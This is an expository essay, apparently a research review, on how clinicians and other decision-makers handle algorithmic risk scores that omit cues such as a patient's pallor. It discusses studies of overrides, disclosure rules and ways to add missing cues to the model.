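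Radiologists rejected some of the AI's findings without careful consideration. The AI's alert included a picture of the suspicious area, and the software recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over it. The quarter of radiologists who did this least often (for 8% of alerts) and the quarter who did it most often (for 45%) each rejected 19% of the AI's positive findings, while a group in between rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group may have been bypassing the AI, while the second examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree.

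The study does not report why radiologists rejected particular findings. Some may have used the patient's symptoms or blood tests, and others may have read the scan differently. So the study cannot show whether overrides based on information that the AI lacked were right more often than other overrides.

### Catching a faulty score

A fault in a child welfare screening tool gave researchers a clearer standard for judging overrides. For some time after Allegheny County introduced the tool, it treated parts of some families' histories as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that call workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

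The workers corrected for many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. They were less successful when the score was too high. When the tool wrongly marked reports for mandatory investigation, the workers had 57% of them investigated, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked. They noticed some of these false alarms but followed most of them, perhaps because dismissing one required a supervisor's approval.

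This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because the researchers could calculate a corrected score for every report, whether or not anyone investigated it. But the corrected score is only a better prediction, and a child with a low score may still be in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at whether families received services after an investigation. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. This result supports the workers' judgement, but it is subject to the selective labels problem because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that the workers screened out.

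The workers could still see the correct histories in the county's database, so the missing information was not truly unrecorded. They also had what the caller told them, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two sources. It does show that people can correct for a gap without being told about it, since the workers apparently did not know that the tool had a fault. However, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether new staff would do as well.

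### Why the test fails for treatments

The pair-swapping test works best when a decision does not affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) ext ​ends the test to decisions meant to affect the outcome, in a study of advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers met students whom software had helped identify as at risk, and recorded what they did, such as recommending a change of courses. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, this kind of advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points compared with standard advice.

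Schechtman and colleagues asked whether the advisers used information that an algorithm could not have had. Among students with similar recorded data, five kinds of intervention were still related to later results, and the advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances in their notes. The researchers estimate that two out of three interventions were "plausibly" well targeted.

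Schechtman and colleagues cannot go further than "plausibly" because, as they prove, data from ordinary practice cannot by themselves show that someone targeted an intervention well. Suppose an adviser tosses a coin to decide which of two identical students gets extra tutoring, and the tutoring works. The tutored student will do better, so the adviser's decision will be related to the outcome even though she had no reason to choose that student. The trial doesn't solve the problem, because it assigned students at random to the whole programme and left the choice of intervention to the advisers. The same objection applies to a nurse's overrides if the critical care team helps patients whether or not they are ashen.

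### Judges who override an algorithm

The best evidence on whether overrides improve decisions comes from American bail judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial, often with an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judges also see the defendant and hear things the algorithm has no data on. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who frequently overrode the algorithm, both to release defendants and to detain them.

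Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge will have fewer released defendants who commit misconduct just by detaining more people. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores.

Some of those defendants were in jail, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. They estimated this using the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose one judge releases 70% of low-scoring defendants and another releases 95%. Their defendants are alike on average, so the more lenient judge's results show how many of the people detained by the stricter one would have got into trouble. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below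 a given score had gone free. This required extending the trend beyond the most lenient judge, but several ways of doing so gave similar results.

Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

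The two groups of judges used the recorded data in much the same way, and overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To show this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so the extra information they used improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, so the extra information was mostly noise for them.

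In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, although that case contained no information about the next defendant. A doctor whose patient has just died despite a reassuring risk score may react the same way.

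These results fit Paul Meehl's warning that people find too many exceptions to a formula, but they also show that a minority can choose exceptions well. A court or hospital could not identify that minority by override rate, since its members overrode the formula about as often as everyone else. It would have to check how each person's overrides turned out, which is close to what Meehl proposed.

Doctors may do better than judges. A severe bleed or an ashen face probably predicts what will happen within days better than a defendant's manner predicts what he will do over several months. Doctors also have legitimate aims other than prediction. Bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that increases misconduct is a mistake by that standard. But a doctor who respects a patient's refusal of intensive care has made no mistake, even if the patient dies.

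Researchers could use the same approach in hospitals where patients are assigned to doctors largely by chance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use near-random assignment to radiologists to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' skill and patients' health.

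## Is it better to disclose the gap, ask for the cue or add it to the model?

A hospital that knows its model lacks a cue can tell clinicians about the gap, ask them how far the cue should shift the estimate, or add the cue to the model. It can also decide which cases to leave to the model and which to the clinician. Adding the cue has the best evidence, but works only for cues that patients or staff can record routinely. For a cue such as pallor, asking clinicians for an adjustment looks more promising than only telling them about the gap, although the main test of this approach used students and online workers.

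### What a useful notice would contain

A notice beside a NEWS2 score could read:

> This score uses breathing rate, oxygen saturation, oxygen treatment, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. It does not use skin colour, effort of breathing or the ability to walk. If the patient looks ashen or is newly unable to walk, the risk is probably higher than the score suggests. Laboured breathing adds less than you might think, because the score already counts breathing rate and oxygen. Adjusting the score is only appropriate if you have seen the patient.

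The notice lists the inputs to prevent double counting. It also gives a direction for each cue, unlike the reminders in Holstein and colleagues' housing experiment. The advice to leave the score alone is for the doctor on the telephone.

The notice lists only three missing cues, although NEWS2 also leaves out age, pain, urine output and chronic illness. Every model leaves out many facts about a patient, and clinicians would probably stop reading a long list. The cues worth listing are fairly common, easy to see, and informative even when the score is known. Inability to walk meets all three conditions, at least among the Malawian inpatients described earlier.

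The nurse can't tell from the notice how far to raise her estimate. In the Malawian data, inability to walk roughly doubled the odds of death among patients with similar scores, but those patients were very different from patients in an English emergency department. A hospital would need to follow up its own patients before putting a number on the notice.

Showing the notice with every score would also add clutter to a screen that clinicians already ignore. A hospital could show it only when the score is just below the threshold for calling the critical care team, since a modest adjustment could then change the response.

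### American disclosure rules

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certified health-record software. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) revised the criteria for software that supports clinical decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". These included who built the tool and who paid for it, the intended patients, the training data, the known risks and limits, and the plans for monitoring it.

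Few of the attributes concerned inputs. Developers had to state whether a tool used certain personal details, such as race, sex and date of birth, and whether it used data on social circumstances or health status, including how well a patient functions. They did not have to list every input or say what was missing. A nurse could therefore have found out whether a sepsis model used the patient's age, but she would have learned that it did not use skin colour only if the developer chose to mention this as a limitation.

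The requirement also applied only to tools that came as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). It would not have covered a model that a hospital had built itself.

ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. It first proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, and one of the revisions eliminated the source attributes, which ONC calls the AI "model card". The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The rule still abolishes the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it also drops developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Health Data,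 Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, and the old requirement remains in force until then.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. ONC's argument is a good reason not to rely on a page that a busy nurse must find and open, but a weaker reason to give up on a sentence beside the score.

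Hospitals can still require the information by contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand all 31 attributes at purchase and after every update. A hospital that wants to write a notice like the one above should also ask for the full list of inputs, which the federal rule never guaranteed.

Hospital staff and patients seem to want to know about a model's data. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals for a panel that included clinicians, software developers, patients and students. In the first workshop, before the organisers had suggested any answers, the nature of the data was one of the things participants mentioned most often. Later, human review of automated decisions was the most important requirement, for 84% of participants. The panel was a small group of volunteers, and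 the workshops did not test whether getting what they wanted improved their decisions. Human review would correct for a missing cue only if the reviewer had seen the patient or asked someone who had.

### Asking for an adjustment

A notice leaves the clinician to decide how far to adjust the estimate and how much weight to give her own view. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, studied a way to have an algorithm do part of that work. The person answers a question, and the algorithm makes the final prediction using the answer as one more input.

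The researchers compare asking a person for their whole forecast with asking how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the person has. They call this change the private information adjustment, and they prove that asking for it leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

Random error matters because people don't weigh the same facts the same way every time. A nurse who gives an overall estimate has to weigh the patient's colour, pulse, oxygen and blood pressure, and she may weigh the pulse heavily in the morning and lightly in the afternoon. The model already uses the pulse, oxygen and blood pressure consistently, so her opinion of them adds only noise. If she gives an adjustment for colour alone, most of that noise never reaches the software.

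Among the 1,000 patients to whom a calibrated model gave a 20% risk, the correct adjustment was 45 percentage points up for the 100 who looked gravely ill and 5 points down for the other 900. If the software makes no adjustment, the mean squared error is 225.

Suppose a nurse's answers are right on average, but her judgement of the patients' appearance has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and her weighing of the vital signs has a separate one of 12 points. An adjustment contains only the 5-point error. A whole estimate contains both errors, which combine to 13 points (the square root of 5² + 12²). If the software learns from past cases how much weight to give her answer, the best fixed weight and the resulting mean squared error are:

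weight = 225/(225 + e²), mean squared error = 225e²/(225 + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the error in her answer.

| What the nurse supplies | Error in her answer | Best weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 225 |
| Whole estimate | 13 points | 0.57 | 96.5 |
| Adjustment for appearance | 5 points | 0.90 | 22.5 |

The nurse's adjustment removes 90% of the model's error, and her whole estimate removes 57%. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the adjustment's advantage grows with the random error people make in using the algorithm's data and shrinks with the error they make in using their own information. If the nurse's error in judging appearance were 20 points instead of 5, the mean squared errors would be 144 for the adjustment and 159 for the whole estimate. A perfectly consistent forecaster would be equally accurate with either method.

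Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. In the demand experiments described earlier, which Tong also worked on, people likewise made smaller errors when they used their private information only to adjust the algorithm's prediction.

Asking a nurse on a ward to adjust the model's prediction would work only if the nurse knew what the model already used, so the nurse would still need a list of its inputs.

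Nurses might also consistently ask for adjustments that are too large. Software can correct for this by scaling them down, provided the hospital records each adjustment and what happened to the patient. These records could also provide the check on individual clinicians that Meehl wanted. But when a nurse raises a patient's risk, that usually gets the patient more treatment, and if the treatment works, an adjustment that was right will look too large.

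The form would also need to distinguish a patient who looks normal, whose risk estimate should come down a little, from one nobody has looked at. A nurse in a hurry might leave the box blank in both cases. Patients at moderate risk have observations every hour, so even a ten-second question would take up a lot of nursing time.

### Could a language model ask?

A clinician who types a case into a language model may forget to mention something she saw, and the model could ask her about it. In 2024 Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested language models with MediQ, which gave them only part of a patient's case and let them ask for the rest before answering a medical question. Models that were only instructed to ask questions gave less accurate answers. Accuracy improved when the models first had to judge whether they had enough information to answer, but it remained below that of models given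 the whole case from the start.

Models have improved a great deal since MediQ, so its results are a poor guide to how well current ones would do. They still show that a model can ask questions without asking the right ones. The missing facts in MediQ also came from a written case. At a bedside, the model would have to ask about something nobody had written down, and the clinician might have to go back to the patient to answer.

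### Adding patients' own reports

If a cue is in the model, nobody has to remember it or decide how much it should count. *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data, Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Parikh, Hasler and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 12,350 cancer outpatients at two University of Pennsylvania practices. One model estimated the risk of death within 180 days from about 200 variables in the health record, such as laboratory results and other illnesses. Another also used questionnaires in which patients rated their symptoms, quality of life and performance status.

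The questionnaires raised the area under the curve from 0.82 to 0.86 at the larger practice and from 0.86 to 0.89 at the other, a community practice. When the larger practice flagged everyone with an estimated risk of at least 10%, the share of deaths it caught rose from 61% to 67%, with no clear change in false alarms.

At the larger practice, 5.7% of patients died, so among 1,000 of its patients, the model with questionnaires would identify about 38 of those who die instead of 35. Parikh and colleagues say that the questionnaires would identify 60 to 80 more high-risk patients in a population of 1,000, but that figure would be right for 1,000 patients who all went on to die. The three additional patients might get a timely conversation about their wishes, which could well justify using a questionnaire that patients already fill in but would be a small benefit from introducing a new one.

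The results also show how much a cue can overlap with the record. Taken alone, each step down in patients' self-rated performance status multiplied the odds of death by 2.13. When the researchers held the record-based estimate constant, the ratings that still mattered multiplied the odds by 1.53 at most. An oncologist who adjusted the old model's estimate by 2.13 would have overcorrected, whereas the new model estimates the overlap from data.

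The main drawback is that many patients don't fill in questionnaires. Only 47.5% of these patients did, 31.4% at the community practice and 54.7% at the larger one. Of those who completed them, 73% were White, compared with 61% of those who did not. The researchers adjusted for this statistically when measuring accuracy, but a hospital using the model would still have only the record for patients who didn't answer, so the benefit would go disproportionately to White patients.

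Adding a cue also changes what clinicians should do with the estimate. An oncologist who has learned to discount the old model's estimates for patients who spend most of the day in bed should largely stop doing so once the new model includes their performance status. But if one of these patients skipped the questionnaire, the oncologist should still discount the estimate. The screen would therefore have to show whether the model had each patient's answers.

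### Faces and charting habits

Some unrecorded cues can be added automatically. FaceAge, which Dennis Bontempi and colleagues described in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, estimates a person's biological age from a photograph of the face. Patients with cancer looked, on average, nearly five years older than they were, and those who looked older tended to die sooner. When doctors had the system's output, the area under the curve for their survival predictions in patients receiving palliative treatment rose from 0.74 to 0.80.

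FaceAge captures part of what a doctor means by saying that a patient looks old for her years. Looking ashen this morning is a different cue, and a photograph from the day she registered would not show it. Unlike a pulse rate, a face identifies the patient, so a hospital needs consent and secure storage. It would also have to check that the age estimates are equally accurate for patients with different skin tones, because any error in them would enter the risk estimate without anyone noticing.

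CONCERN, a system developed by Sarah Rossetti's team at Columbia University, needs no new data. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take observations more often than the rules require and write more comments. CONCERN uses these charting patterns to estimate the patient's risk of deteriorating. The model can therefore account for nurses' worry without their having to put it into words, which suits those in Douw and colleagues' review who could give no reason beyond a gut feeling.

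The evidence for CONCERN is unusually strong because it includes patients' outcomes. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue usual care. Over a year and more than 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower in the units with CONCERN, and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because staff acted sooner on patients who were getting worse.

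The trial supports the whole package of scores, displays and staff training. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' worry, because no group received a similar system built on vital signs alone. It also did not measure whether clinicians relied on the score more because it reflected nurses' concern.

Using charting this way has two risks. The first is double counting. A nurse who sees a high score may take it as independent confirmation of her worry, when her worry produced the score through her charting. A notice could warn her about this. The second risk is that the link between worry and charting could change. If a short-staffed ward records fewer observations, the model may give its patients lower scores, and if nurses learn that extra comments raise the score, some may write them for that purpose. Allegheny County's designers did not tell call workers the screening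 tool's inputs because they feared this kind of manipulation.

### Which cues belong in the model

A cue is a good candidate for the model if people can record it consistently and it matters for many patients. The ability to walk five steps is one. Testing it takes less than a minute, and staff could enter the result with the vital signs. The form would need a separate answer for patients with an old injury or disability.

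Pallor is harder to record consistently because it depends on the light, the patient's usual colour and the observer, so an adjustment from the nurse makes more sense. For something as rare as Professor Glotz's broken leg, neither a new field nor a routine question is worth the effort, because there would be too few cases for a model to learn from. In those cases the clinician only needs permission to override the model.

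A patient's wishes belong in a risk estimate only if they change the treatment and so the outcome. If the 74-year-old woman doesn't want intensive care, the software should show that next to her score.

### Leaving some cases to one side

The remedies so far assume that the clinician and the model work on every case together, but this often does not improve on the better of the two working alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 studies. People with an algorithm's help did better than both the people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of them.

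In principle, a case should go to the model alone when the clinician has little to add or tends to add noise, and to the clinician alone when she has a strong cue and the model's estimate would mostly pull her away from it. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose we use the clinician's own estimate for the patients who look gravely ill and the model's 20% for everyone else. The mean squared error is then 45, much lower than either achieves alone but higher than the 28.1 from averaging the two in every case. Dividing the cases is therefore mainly useful when people combine estimates badly, as the radiologists did when they counted the same X-ray twice.

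It also requires someone to sort the patients. The model gave all 1,000 the same estimate, so software cannot pick out the 100 who look gravely ill. Alur and colleagues' policy for patients with bleeding avoided this problem by identifying a type of patient for whom doctors' judgement was useful, but it could do so only with recorded data.

McLaughlin and Spiess let the software recommend an action, recommend against it or make no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes a person away from the recommended action. A recommendation then changes the decision only when the person would have chosen otherwise and is willing to follow it. Designers should therefore look for the cases that people get wrong on their own, instead of building the most accurate predictor of the outcome and showing its prediction every time.

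They tested this in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, when they are uncertain. People who used it did better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm on its own. A hospital version might flag patients who look well but whose measurements are slowly worsening, and not flag ashen patients, whom nurses already worry about. To build it, researchers would need records of what nurses decided without advice, and those become harder to collect once a score is in routine use.

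### What clinicians do when the model is silent

Withholding a prediction has its own effect on clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied selective prediction, in which software withholds some of its predictions and tells the clinician that it has done so. Designers of such software usually assume that clinicians will then decide as if there were no AI.

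In the experiment, 259 clinicians in nine American states read written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided separately on antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI used X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details, while the clinicians also had the patient's history, medicines and examination findings. Each clinician worked through three cases without the AI and then six with it. About half saw all of its predictions. For the rest, the researchers replaced some with the message "the model defers to you".

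The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The experiment therefore tested how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal filter. A real system would have to rely on the model's uncertainty, and would still show clinicians some wrong predictions made with high confidence.

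The table shows the results for the diagnoses on which the filter would have withheld the prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment they caused, but clinicians who got the message missed as many needed treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure. A patient with pneumonia who goes without antibiotics can be worse off than a patient who gets them needlessly.

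Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but people can pass such a check and still make that mistake. The displayed predictions may also have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or haste may also have contributed to the difference from the first row. The two groups with AI worked under the same conditions, so order cannot explain why withholding failed to reduce missed treatments.

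Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. Still, the difference is some reason to try teaching clinicians what the message means.

Clinicians could misread a notice about a missing cue in the same way. A nurse who reads that a score "does not use skin colour" may conclude that colour doesn't matter, or that someone else has checked it. The notice should include an instruction to check it. When a prediction is withheld, the equivalent notice would instruct clinicians to assess the patient for pneumonia and remind them that the missing prediction is not evidence against it. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one message, so we don't know whether better wording would prevent the missed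 treatments.

Even a well-worded message will appear only when the recorded data trigger it. If the 74-year-old woman's measurements are typical for a score of 5, the software will still show her estimate, however ashen she looks. The nurse must then decide not to use the model for this patient, and hospital rules must allow the nurse to do so.
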